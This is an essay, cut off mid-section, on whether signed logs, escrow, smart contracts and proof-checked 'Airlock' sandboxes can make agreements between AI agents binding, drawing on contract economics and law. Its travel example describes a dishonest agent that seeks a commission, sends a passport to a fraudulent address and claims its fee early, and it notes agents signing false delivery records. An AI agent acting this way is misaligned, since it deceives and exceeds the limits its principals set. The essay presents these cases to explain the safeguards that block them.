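# Recorded agreements between AI agents as credible commitments

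## What a recorded agreement is and what commitment requires

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. It may look for suppliers, negotiate prices, place orders and delegate work to other agents. When two agents reach a deal, they can store it as a recorded agreement, a text that both sides sign digitally and keep in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. They can also write the deal as a program that transfers the money automatically once its conditions are met. Many people who propose ways for AI systems to cooperate assume that such agreements bind the parties. Since at least the 1950s, economists have studied whether contracts do this, and the same question applies to agreements between AI agents.

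In a simple example, a supplier's agent offers to tailor a data feed to the systems of one buyer's agent. The tailoring costs the supplier 60. The feed is worth 100 to that buyer and nothing to anyone else, since nobody else runs those systems. The agents agree on a price of 80, payable on delivery. If both keep their word, each side gains 20. The problem is that the supplier spends first and the buyer pays afterwards.

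### Hold-up, and what makes a promise credible

Once the feed exists, the supplier has spent the 60 whether or not it sells the feed. The buyer's agent can then refuse to pay 80 and offer less, and the supplier, which has no other customer, is better off accepting any price above zero than keeping the feed. Suppose the two bargain again and split the 100 equally, as economists usually assume for parties of equal bargaining strength. The supplier gets 50, which is 10 less than it spent. A supplier that expects this won't build the feed, and the buyer then gets nothing instead of the 20 it would have gained by paying 80.

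Economists call this hold-up: one party uses its partner's sunk investment to force better terms after the agreement. It doesn't depend on an equal split. The supplier needs 60 of the 100 to break even, so it will refuse the deal if it expects bargaining to leave it with less. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't cover it. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal. A plant owner who expects this may build halfway between several mines instead and pay more for transport. This precaution wastes resources, whereas a hold-up payment only transfers money between the parties.

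Both sides may have investments to make. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) gives an example with invented numbers for two real firms, Apple and its glass supplier Corning. Apple can spend 5 to redesign its phone so that the glass is worth 40 to it instead of 32. Corning can spend 5 to cut its production cost from 16 to 10. Each investment more than pays for itself, and if both firms invest, the total gain is 20 after investment costs. But if the firms reset the price afterwards and split each improvement equally, Apple keeps 4 of its 8 and Corning keeps 3 of its 6. Each would get back less than the 5 it spent, so neither invests, and the total gain falls to 16.

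The buyer of the data feed has no way to commit itself. A commitment is credible when keeping it will be the promiser's best or only option when the time comes, and the other side can see this. Breach must therefore be impossible or lose the promiser more than it gains. The buyer gains 30 by paying 50 instead of 80, so it must expect to lose more than 30 if it does. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) gives much the same condition. It says a commitment works if the party cannot reverse it, or can do so only at a great loss, like a general who burns the bridges behind the army. Commitments that can be reversed with little loss win few concessions from the other side.

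Game theorists test whether a promise or threat is credible using Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be a best reply from every point that play could reach. A Nash equilibrium requires only that each plan be a best reply to the other's, so the plans may include promises and threats that a player would not carry out when the time came. Suppose the supplier announces that it will destroy the feed rather than accept less than 80, and the buyer can make only one offer. If the buyer believes the announcement, it offers 80, the supplier invests, and neither can do better by changing its own plan alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the supplier's plan is not subgame perfect, because a supplier that was actually offered 50 would take it. A recorded agreement binds if the plan to perform it passes Selten's test.

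The remedies can look odd because a party can gain by exposing itself to a penalty. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house but wants it for 16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000. Any higher price is now a bad deal for the buyer, so the seller must accept 16,000 or lose the sale. The essay makes a similar point about promises. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, and the right is valuable because nobody will lend to, or contract with, a party whose promises cannot be enforced. In the data-feed deal, a buyer that the supplier could successfully sue for the full 80, at little cost, ends up 20 better off than a buyer that it could not.

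The house buyer used commitment to pressure the seller. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä argues that AI systems' ability to bind themselves can likewise make threats more effective, though it can also stabilise agreements.

Breach can be expensive even without a court. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because each side values the future deals it would lose by cheating. Suppose the buyer and supplier expect to repeat the data-feed deal, and the supplier will stop dealing with the buyer permanently after one hold-up. A hold-up then gains the buyer 30 once and loses it 20 on every later deal. If *d* is the chance, after each deal, that another will follow, the expected loss is 20(*d* + *d*² + …), or 20*d*/(1 − *d*), which reaches 30 at *d* = 0.6. If the chance of further business is below 60 per cent, the buyer expects to gain more from a hold-up than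 it loses, so its promise needs some other support to be credible.

The buyer could pay part of the price early. If it hands over 30 before the work starts and the parties later split the 100, the supplier collects 80 in all and each side gains 20, as planned. Hart allows for the same remedy in the coal case, with the mine paying the plant up front to build next door. This works only if the contract can tie the payment to the investment. Otherwise the supplier can take the 30 and do no tailoring, which leaves it with more than the 20 it would gain by tailoring. So the parties have to write down what "tailoring the feed" means, in terms that someone else can enforce.

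### Why no contract covers everything

As a working definition, an incomplete contract does not specify, or cannot enforceably specify, what each party must do in every situation that may arise. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of the field, complained that economists had no clear definition and simply recognised an incomplete contract when they saw it. Economists do broadly agree on the sources of incompleteness, of which Tirole lists three.

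The first kind of gap comes from events that nobody foresaw. For example, the buyer might suffer a break-in halfway through the tailoring and move to a different database, while the specification still describes the old one. The second comes from the cost of writing. Even if agents could think of every such event, describing them all might cost more than the deal is worth, and the data-feed deal is worth only 40 to the two sides together. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, adds that parties use rules of thumb and leave gaps because thinking through the contingencies takes effort. An AI agent that drafts quickly and can run through a thousand scenarios before signing should leave fewer gaps of these two kinds.

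It will do much less about the third source, the cost of enforcement. A court has to understand the terms and establish what happened before it can apply them. Economists therefore distinguish observable facts, which the parties can see, from verifiable facts, which a party can also prove to whoever enforces the contract. Hart and Moore (1988) argue in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* that the difficulty starts at drafting, because the parties may be unable to describe the possible situations in enough detail for an outsider to tell later which one occurred. If the data feed slows during busy hours, for example, both agents can see the delay, but neither may be able to show a judge how much of it is the supplier's fault and how much comes from the buyer's own network.

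In a case from 1901, the Alaska Packers Association had hired fishermen in San Francisco for 50 dollars each for the season, plus two cents a salmon, and shipped them north to its cannery. On arrival they refused to fish for less than 100 dollars plus the two cents. This may have been a hold-up, since the company had already paid to transport them, or a response to changed conditions, since the fishermen may have had grounds to think the company's nets were inadequate. The trial court upheld the new wage, but the appeals court struck it down. Holden and Malani take the disagreement as one hint that the decisive facts were not verifiable, and they cite later research according to which neither court fully understood what had happened.

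Some facts are not even observable to the other party. Schelling's examples include a vote sold in a secret ballot and an employee's promise not to steal from stock. The usual solution is to contract on something measurable that is correlated with what one wants, as when a firm pays a salesman according to his sales rather than his effort. The data-feed contract could require the feed to be online 99 per cent of the time, but that would give the supplier no particular reason to keep the feed useful.

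Verifiability also depends on who or what enforces the agreement. A judge can hear evidence on whether a feed was "reasonably fresh". A program that releases payment can read a delay in milliseconds, but it cannot decide whether the delay was reasonable unless the parties give it a way to get a judgment from outside. Moving enforcement from a court to code therefore makes it easier to prove facts that a computer already measures and harder to prove matters of quality or good faith.

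Tirole raised an objection to the first of the three sources. In the standard models, parties cannot describe future events but know exactly how those events will affect their profits. The supplier need not guess which excuse the buyer will use to reopen the price; it only has to expect 50. Tirole argues that parties with this much foresight could often write a contract that works without the missing descriptions. For instance, the contract could have them report what happened after the event and make payments depend on their reports. Some of these schemes work less well if the parties can renegotiate afterwards. The objection also does not apply to real surprises, where the parties did not foresee the payoffs either.

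### What a signed log proves

The cryptography behind a recorded agreement starts with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string, its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing the price from 80 to 90 gives an entirely different one. A well-designed function also makes it impractical to construct a second text with the same fingerprint.

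Next, the agents sign the agreement. Each agent holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines signing as attaching a mark that only the holder of a key can make and anyone can check. In practice the agent signs the hash, which ties the mark to that exact text. *Fetch.ai* (2025), a paper on the agent platform of that name, describes an auction in which each courier's agent computes a hash of its bid and signs it, and the logistics agent checks the signature. For a deal, both sides sign, and the acceptance can include the hash of the offer it answers, which prevents the buyer from pretending to have accepted an earlier draft at 70.

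Two signed copies already show what the parties agreed, and a log protects the history around the agreement. In the simplest design, each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A Merkle tree does the same job more efficiently. The software hashes every entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one string remains, the root. Anyone who has kept the root can detect a change to any entry. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) proposes Merkle trees for the logs of negotiating agents, anchored to a blockchain so that outsiders can check them. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers that everyone on the network can read and nobody can rewrite without enormous computing power.

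A signed record does not by itself prove when it was made, because the date inside it is only the signer's claim. Better evidence comes from a third party, such as a timestamping service that countersigns the hash, or from a blockchain entry that contains the root, which shows that the text existed no later than the entry. Keys also change over the years. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), who designed a system of signed records for deals between firms' agents in *From Conversations to Commitments*, point out that checking an old signature requires trusted evidence of which key was in force at the time. One of the two identity schemes they discuss keeps no history of key changes. The participants also keep separate stores, with no agreed order of events across them. If the buyer withdraws its offer at about the moment the supplier accepts it, the records may not show which came first, even if both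 stores are intact.

With care, a party can prove that a particular key signed a particular text by a particular date. This proof settles many disputes, but not whether the signer had authority. In Eberhardt and Habiba's main example, an airline's agent books stranded passengers into three hotels. A valid signature traces the acceptance to an account's key but doesn't show that the account holder is authorized to bind the airline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore calls for linking every agent to a principal in a way that any counterparty can check. Even with that link, the agent may have exceeded its budget.

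A log is also not evidence that anyone did the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that a participant who signs an entry vouches for it. The action may still never have taken place. The supplier's agent can sign "feed delivered" over an empty file, and the log will preserve the false entry unchanged. A hotel's agent can sign a confirmation when the hotel has set no room aside. Genuine records can also mislead in combination. Eberhardt and Habiba describe a compliance check on one version of an offer followed by acceptance of a revised version. Both entries are authentic, but nobody has checked the terms the parties agreed to.

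Two agents can record the same agreement and still interpret its terms differently. Both may hold the same text, with the same hash, promising a "real-time" feed, when the supplier meant an update every minute and the buyer one every second. The matching hashes show only that the text is the same.

### Three grades of recorded agreement

Recorded agreements differ in how much happens without anyone's further consent. At the lowest grade, the parties only sign and log the deal. If the buyer takes the feed and offers 50, the supplier can prove beyond reasonable doubt that the buyer's key signed a promise of 80. Whether this proof helps depends on who will act on it. Suppose a lawsuit would certainly recover the missing 30 but cost the supplier an unrecoverable 40. The threat to sue then fails Selten's test because suing would leave the supplier 10 worse off. The buyer knows this, so the supplier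 still gets only 50 despite its proof.

The next grade adds escrow and automatic execution. In escrow, a third party or a program holds money until a condition is met. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, records such an agreement in a form with nine fields, including the two agents' addresses, the item, the price, the delivery deadline, an arbitrator and whether the deal requires escrow. The buyer signs first, then the seller, and the money goes into escrow. The deal is then marked as delivered and finally as completed. Either party can cancel before the money enters escrow, and the deal can still be disputed afterward. On a blockchain, a program that carries out an agreement automatically is called a smart contract. Holden and Malani stress that nobody can practically stop one once it is running.

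In the data feed example, the buyer puts its 80 in escrow before the supplier spends the 60, so it can no longer simply keep 30 of it. But the program still needs a way to check that the supplier has delivered. If it waits for the buyer's confirmation, the buyer can hold up the supplier again by offering to confirm in return for 30 back. If it pays whenever the supplier reports delivery, the supplier can send an empty file and still be paid. Somebody or something has to report on the outside world, a role that blockchain engineers call the oracle. The AESP form includes a field for an arbitrator because that report may be wrong or disputed. Escrow solves the hold-up problem to the extent that the program can verify delivery.

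Escrow also controls only what is in escrow. Suppose the supplier's agent must see some of the buyer's customer data to do the tailoring, and promises not to pass it on. Holding 80 in escrow does not prevent a leak, and refunding the money does not undo one. At the highest grade, therefore, software checks each of the agent's actions before it runs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works out one version, in which the agent operates inside a sealed environment and must attach to each action a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. The supplier's agent could then send customer data only to recipients named in the contract, even if it intended otherwise or someone had tampered with it.

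The checker works from the clauses the parties wrote, in a language precise enough for a machine to check. If the buyer changes its database halfway through the job, the supplier's agent can still do anything the old specification allows, including finishing a feed that no longer fits the database.

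## The case that code can bind AI agents

Researchers in cooperative AI look for ways to help people and machines improve their joint welfare, and they treat commitment as one of the abilities that agents need. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), an agenda for the field, uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why better information and communication are not enough. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

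Suppose two agents each hold a dataset that the other wants. When one sends a copy, the sender loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. If both send, each gains 2, and if neither sends, both get 0. Whatever the other does, each agent is better off by 1 if it withholds, so neither sends. Both agents already know this, and talking doesn't change the payoffs.

If one agent commits to sending its data no matter what, the other takes the data and keeps its own. The first agent has to commit to sending if and only if the other sends, which leaves the other a choice between a payoff of 2 and a payoff of 0. Dafoe and colleagues note that such conditional commitments are harder to construct, probably because the agent must bind itself to a pattern of behaviour and not just to one act. In human society, most conditional commitments may need the consent of several parties, as a legal contract does. One exception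 is a compact among US states in which each state promises its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states promise the same.

The agenda lists several sources of commitment. A good reputation works as collateral because an agent that cheats loses it. Agents can delegate decisions to an authority they trust, or sign contracts that a legal system enforces. Smart contracts and tamper-resistant hardware might let them make binding contracts without a central authority.

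In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) list commitment devices among the shared technical systems that agents will need, alongside identity schemes and communication protocols. They expect software to be the more fruitful route to commitment in the short term, because many existing devices, including legal contracts, rely on threats or social norms, and it is unclear how reliably agents built on language models respond to either. An agent can already write a smart contract, put it on a blockchain and let its counterparty inspect the code. Chan and colleagues imagine agents pooling money for public goods through Kickstarter-style pledges, which take effect only if enough participants make them. Agents that run AI companies might even agree not to build systems above some level of capability without safeguards, as long as the others hold back too.

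### Agents that read each other's code

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out in 2004 how programs could make conditional commitments of this kind. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing an action. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one, which makes it a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

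Tennenholtz's example, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both agents in the data exchange submit CliqueBot, both send their data and gain 2. If one agent submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot withholds its data, so the agent that switched gets 0 at best. Neither agent has a reason to switch, so the promise to cooperate is credible.

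CliqueBot is brittle because renaming one variable in one of two copies makes them defect on each other. A later program, DupocBot, looks for a formal proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. This result is less obvious, since each program seems to wait for a proof about the other. It rests on Löb's theorem in logic, which says that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that the two programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can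 prove this implication from the source code. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then gives a proof of P, which the programs find.

All this works only if the program a player shows is the one that runs, and the player can't swap it afterwards. Reading code is also hard in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), program analysis proved so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a successor tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. More recently, researchers have used language models to read the code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the models write strategies in Python and develop ways to parse the opponent's program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters, which infer what the opponent's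 code means without a formal proof. This loses DupocBot's guarantee, because a model can misread a program. Often the code isn't available at all. Duclaux and colleagues point out that one agent may be able to question a deployed model without seeing its internals.

### Contracts that move rewards

The agents could instead leave each other's code alone and change the rewards each one receives. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies this in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to collect numerical rewards in a shared environment. The paper adds a step in which one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between the agents under stated conditions. If the others agree, the transfers happen automatically.

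Suppose the contract for the data exchange requires any agent that withholds data to pay the other 1.5. If both withhold, the payments cancel out. One agent's gains are then as follows.

| | The other sends | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Send, no contract | 2 | −1 |
| Withhold, no contract | 3 | 0 |
| Send, with contract | 2 | 0.5 |
| Withhold, with contract | 1.5 | 0 |

With the contract in force, sending is better whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 would do.

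The central theorem is that if the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. Without a deal the other agent gets 0, so it will accept any contract that leaves it with slightly more than that. The proposer keeps the rest, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. Here it would propose the 1.5 penalty plus a payment to itself of just under 2. Both agents would then send their data, for a total of 4. This outcome is "socially optimal" even though nearly all of the reward goes to the proposer, because the term refers only to the sum.

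The theorem needs strong assumptions. It applies to fully observable games, in which every agent sees the whole state of play, and contracts must be able to attach large enough payments to whatever matters. The result can fail if two or more agents can make proposals. Most importantly for recorded agreements, the model does not include the possibility of breaking a contract. The theorem therefore shows what binding transfers would achieve, but not whether anything makes them bind.

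The model also leaves out facts that the agents can see but not prove, such as the cause of the delays in the data feed. A later journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), has a weaker result for games in which agents see only part of the state. Richer sets of contracts still raise total reward in these games, but they are no longer guaranteed to maximize it. The experiments include simulated traffic, pollution and the use of a common resource.

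In Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), agents commit once, before play, to share a proportion of their future rewards, instead of listing actions. Suppose each agent in the data exchange passes on a share *t* of whatever it gains or loses. An agent that withholds while the other sends ends up with 3(1 − *t*) − *t*, or 3 − 4*t*, against 2 if it had sent. Sending is better once *t* exceeds a quarter, whether or not the other agent sends, so each could keep almost three quarters of its own result and still have reason to cooperate. The contract doesn't have to define "sending the data", but somebody has to measure what each side gained, and firms can be good at hiding profits. Willis and colleagues leave open how to enforce the sharing.

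### Escrow that checks the work

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, makes the most confident case that code can enforce agreements between AI agents. Xu argues that courts are no use against an AI agent, because nobody can sue it, imprison it or shame it into keeping its word, and that a smart contract can serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court at once.

In Xu's example, one agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment in a smart contract. The second agent does the work and submits a cryptographic proof of completion. The contract checks the proof and releases the money. The hiring agent therefore can't withhold payment after the work is done, and the second agent can't collect it without doing the work. The agents don't have to trust each other, but both have to trust the contract's code and the blockchain that runs it. Holden and Malani's remedy for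 hold-up also relies on smart contracts.

Unlike the escrow for the data feed, this one needs no oracle, because the proof concerns the computation itself. Xu describes two ways to produce such a proof. A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent show that it ran a given program correctly without revealing the inputs or the output. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of the processor that attests to which code it ran.

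Another argument for code is that agents may make millions of deals too small to enforce any other way. Xu expects agents to pay a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model, and far less for a database record. Card processors charge about 30 cents, or 300 times the price of the answer, plus a percentage, and it would be absurd to sue over a tenth of a cent. Chen and Parker, in *Composable Contracts for Multi-Agent Coordination*, propose extending the idea to long chains of interdependent tasks, using programmable contracts that they say "ensure credible commitments" between agents built on different systems.

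Xu's premise is only partly right, since the people and companies behind an agent may still be liable for what it does. The escrow example is also a favourable case, because the work is delivered with a proof that can be checked. Chan and colleagues write that smart contracts don't apply to agreements that depend on facts such as how a building looks, unless there is a reliable digital link to those facts.

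### A contract that checks every action

Ciliberto and colleagues designed Proof-Carrying Contracts, published in October 2026, for actions outside the blockchain, such as making bookings, sending emails and handling documents. They argue for prevention on the grounds that compensation can't undo every harm and that legal responsibility alone wouldn't give an AI agent a reason to care.

In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment: commitments, including fees, may not exceed 2,000 euros; the passport may go only to the designated consulate; and every hotel booked must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The contract's goal is confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. If the agency's agent reaches it, the agency earns 300 euros,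 which is held in escrow separately from the travel budget. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties appoint what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert. In this case, the expert is an AI model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. Its verdict counts as true under the contract.

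A program called the Airlock holds the escrow and the passport, and the agency's agent runs inside it. The agent can reach the outside world only through the contract's five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim settlement. Anyone may host the Airlock. Before signing, both sides confirm that the host is running the agreed program by using remote attestation, in which the hardware certifies what software is running. This deals with a weakness of program equilibrium, since the parties no longer need to read each other's agents, only the Airlock's published code.

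Each time the agent wants to use a tool, the Airlock takes a model of the tool, which lists every state that could arise while the tool runs, and requires the agent to prove that all of these states satisfy the clauses. In symbols, if D(*s*, *s′*) means that the tool could lead from state *s* to state *s′*, and C(*s′*) means that *s′* respects the contract, the agent must prove that D(*s*, *s′*) implies C(*s′*) for every *s′*. If the agent can't see the whole state, the proof must cover every state consistent with what it can see. It must also allow for changes that happen while the agent prepares its request. After a booking for 900 euros, the agent can prove that another for 1,100 stays within the budget, but it can't prove this for a booking of 1,200, which would exceed the budget.

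The agent has to find the proof, and the Airlock only has to check it, which is much easier. The parties also don't need to write a rule for every kind of payment. They state the budget once, and the agent may spend it in any order and any amounts it can justify.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest agent that tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no proof exists and the booking fails. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock has recorded the first answer. It then books another hotel, rated 8, for 900 euros. Later it downloads an email, supposedly from the visa office, that gives a new address for the passport. The agent believes the email, but the Airlock blocks the passport from being sent because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock stops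 both actions without detecting the commission or the fraud.

The agent also tries to collect its fee while the visa is pending, but the request fails because the agent has no proof that the goal has been met. The same request succeeds once the consulate has granted the visa and all three nights have confirmed bookings. The Airlock pays the 300 euros without needing the family's approval, so the family can't demand a discount in exchange for approving the work. The agency can't keep the money tied up either, because the Airlock starts the refund by the deadline if nobody has proved that the goal was met.

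These rules prevent forbidden actions, but they don't make anyone do the work. If finishing the job would cost the agency another 350 euros, it does better to stop and give up its 300-euro fee. The family then gets its escrow back but no trip, and it may have paid for rooms it can't cancel. The passport clause binds because it can't be breached, while the promise to arrange the trip binds only as long as the fee exceeds the agency's cost of finishing.

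### What the guarantees assume

Ciliberto and colleagues' main theorem is that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, for any agent and any sequence of requests. They checked their proofs in the proof language Lean and published the code. The guarantee depends on the proof checker accepting only valid proofs and on the Airlock running as specified, including the routine that starts the contract and closes it at the deadline. Experts can examine this software once and reuse the result for every later agent.

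Other assumptions concern the world outside the software and are harder to secure. The model of each tool must cover everything the tool might do. Suppose the booking model rules out any charge above the stated amount. If a hotel adds a cleaning fee afterwards, the family can exceed its budget while the records show full compliance. The records must also mean what the parties think they mean. A record that a hotel confirmed a booking remains true even if the hotel cancels the next day. If the agency's fee depends only on confirmations, the agency can collect it even when the family arrives to find no room.

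The agent must have no way around the Airlock, which in practice means running it in a sandbox without an open network connection or access to the Airlock's passwords. But many agents send everything they see to a model on another company's servers. That company then receives the family's information even if the Airlock checks every action, so the parties have to decide whether to allow that.

Finally, the clauses must capture what the parties wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues write that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". They describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. Every action could pass the check and the trip would still be useless. Their own travel contract has a similar gap. Its stated conditions cover the price, the rating and the three nights but not the hotels' location, so the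 Airlock would accept hotels anywhere. A travel agent would know without being told that the hotels should be in the country that issues the visa.

As a remedy, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest software that drafts the clauses, explains them in plain language and looks for absurd results that the contract would allow. It might ask the family whether three hotels in three countries would be acceptable. Reviewed templates for common deals would also help. Both would catch mistakes that a person or program checks for before signing.

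### From design to use

Some of these devices already exist in forms that agents can use. Private companies offer escrow, and Chan and colleagues point out that two agents can use a smart contract with no change to the technology. They see two obstacles to adoption. Many kinds of transaction can't yet take place on a blockchain, and scandals have damaged consumers' trust in the technology.

Technology companies are also standardising how agents pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, uses signed mandates in which a user states what an agent may buy. Merchants and payment firms can then check the agent's authority, which a bare signature would not let them do. A mandate binds the buyer's side to a payment the buyer has authorised, but it does not make the seller deliver. The protocol's publication also does not show how many agents use it.

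The more ambitious designs are further from use. Xu's agent economy is a proposed architecture. Proof-Carrying Contracts has working code, but the paper covers only one agent under one contract and leaves practical testing to later work. Finding the proofs may be the easier part, since language models now produce formal proofs at scale. Ciliberto and colleagues want a test to measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs before they expire, and how much overhead the whole process adds compared with other safeguards. The test should also count completed tasks alongside violations, because an Airlock that refused every request would never let an agent break a contract.

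## The case that a record needs institutions behind it

Nobody can step in once a smart contract is running, which supporters consider an advantage and many lawyers and economists consider a defect. Some of these critics argue that rigid execution removes much of what makes ordinary contracts work. Others don't object to agents recording their deals, or even automating parts of them, but expect the deals to bind only if they are backed by courts, arbitrators, reputation and assets that someone can seize.

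### What a court adds to a contract

A smart contract saves some transaction costs, which are the costs of arranging and enforcing a deal on top of its price, because the parties can't depart from the terms and don't have to pay for a lawsuit. In *Smart contracts vs incomplete contracts*, Vatiero argues that it also adds other transaction costs because the parties can't easily adapt the deal when circumstances change.

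In one of Vatiero's examples, a smart contract immobilises a rented car whenever the renter fails to pay. The owner has an accident at work and needs to get to hospital. The renter is willing to drive but has too little money in a digital wallet, so the car won't start even though both of them want it to. Under an ordinary contract they would drive first, and a court could settle the payment later, probably excusing the renter. Two AI agents might avoid this problem, since they could sign a replacement contract within seconds if the program allowed one.

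They would find it harder to deal with a change that benefits one party, because that party then has no reason to accept new terms. In the 1970s, the aluminium producer Alcoa had a contract with a company called Essex in which the price rose with an index of wholesale prices. When oil prices jumped in 1973–74, Alcoa's electricity costs rose far faster than the index, and Alcoa sued to change the price. The court ruled for Alcoa because it found that the parties had meant the formula to reflect Alcoa's costs. A smart contract would have kept to the formula. Vatiero treats the ruling as an efficient correction, but it also weakened the contract as a commitment, since Essex would have lost its protection against rising prices if that was why it wanted the formula.

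Courts can also supply a term that the contract lacks, which saves the parties work in drafting. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, and a clause about it would save the parties 500 if it did. The clause is worth 0.5 to them, so they should leave it out if it costs more than that to write. If the event happens, a court can fill the gap, and by then it knows which event occurred. Vatiero adds that most contracts never reach a court, because the prospect of a ruling encourages the parties to adjust the terms themselves. Cheap drafting by AI agents weakens this argument only for events the agents think of.

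Default rules are legal terms that apply unless the parties choose otherwise. Rodrigues, in *Law and the Blockchain*, takes her main example from the law of business organisations, which uses them to fill many gaps in the arrangements between a firm's members. She argues that a blockchain has no "legal intervention point" at which the law could insert a missing term.

A judge may still be able to order the party that gained from the program to pay the money back. Gregory Klass, a law professor at Georgetown University, points out that two businesses can sign a legal contract about how they will use a smart contract, and that using one may itself create a legal contract. Scholars disagree about whether it always does. Rodrigues's objection is therefore strongest when the parties are anonymous or beyond the reach of any court.

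The participants who validate a blockchain's transactions can also adopt new rules and even reverse past payments, as a majority on Ethereum did after a theft from a fund called The DAO. Depending on the system, their votes are weighted by computing power or wealth. Vatiero reports that in 2016 four groups controlled more than half of the computing power behind Bitcoin. He imagines a coalition of buyers large enough to cancel the fines protecting their suppliers, who would then invest less. A majority would not rewrite a blockchain over a single payment of 80 for a data feed, but for large sums, or for a clause that thousands of contracts share, the parties depend on a majority that may have its own interest in the result.

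### Vague terms and unenforced rights

Ordinary contracts often contain vague terms such as "reasonable efforts". Sklaroff, in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, argues that this vagueness is useful. It lets parties make an enforceable deal without knowing everything that might happen, and rely on the customs of their trade instead of negotiating every detail. Smart contracts lose this flexibility because a program needs fully defined terms and anonymous parties share no commercial context to give a vague term meaning.

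Sklaroff compares smart contracts with electronic data interchange, a technology from the 1970s that lets firms' computers exchange standard business documents. Enthusiasts expected it to replace paper contracts. It made routine transactions cheaper but left people in charge of decisions, so firms could still settle problems informally. Supporters of smart contracts want to automate those decisions too, so Sklaroff expects smart contracts to cost more than they save in uncertain conditions.

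Part of this argument is out of date, because an AI agent built on a language model can read "reasonable efforts", ask what the other side means by it and look up how the trade uses the phrase. The difficulty now is enforcement, since the program that holds the money still depends on an outside judgment, such as the hotel ratings in Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract.

Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, argues that people use contracts to manage relationships as well as to define duties. In interviews she cites, published in 1963, Stewart Macaulay found that businessmen left many parts of their dealings vaguely planned or only partly settled. Vague terms helped keep long-term relationships stable and flexible. People also sign terms that no court would enforce. Some married couples, for example, agree on a payment for infidelity, and the clause tells each of them what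 the other expects. Employers include bans on working for competitors in places where the law makes them void, and workers who don't know this obey them. Such terms work through conscience or ignorance of the law, and an AI agent may have neither.

Levy and Sklaroff also value the freedom not to enforce a right. Suppose the data feed is offline for slightly longer than the contract allows, in a month when the supplier has made an extra effort to fix a fault on the buyer's side. A sensible buyer would overlook the breach to keep a helpful supplier, but a program would deduct the penalty automatically, although the buyer's agent could send the money back. The same freedom can also support a hold-up, in which a buyer overlooks small breaches for months, then threatens to enforce them all when it wants a lower price. Discretion therefore helps most when both sides want the relationship to continue.

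### Who pays when an agent breaks a deal

The second view is that a record needs outside support. The first argument for it concerns who owes the debt. An AI agent is generally not a legal person, so a supplier can't sue it and it can't own the money it spends. Its operator can also copy, change or delete it. Someone else, usually the principal, must therefore be liable and put up any collateral.

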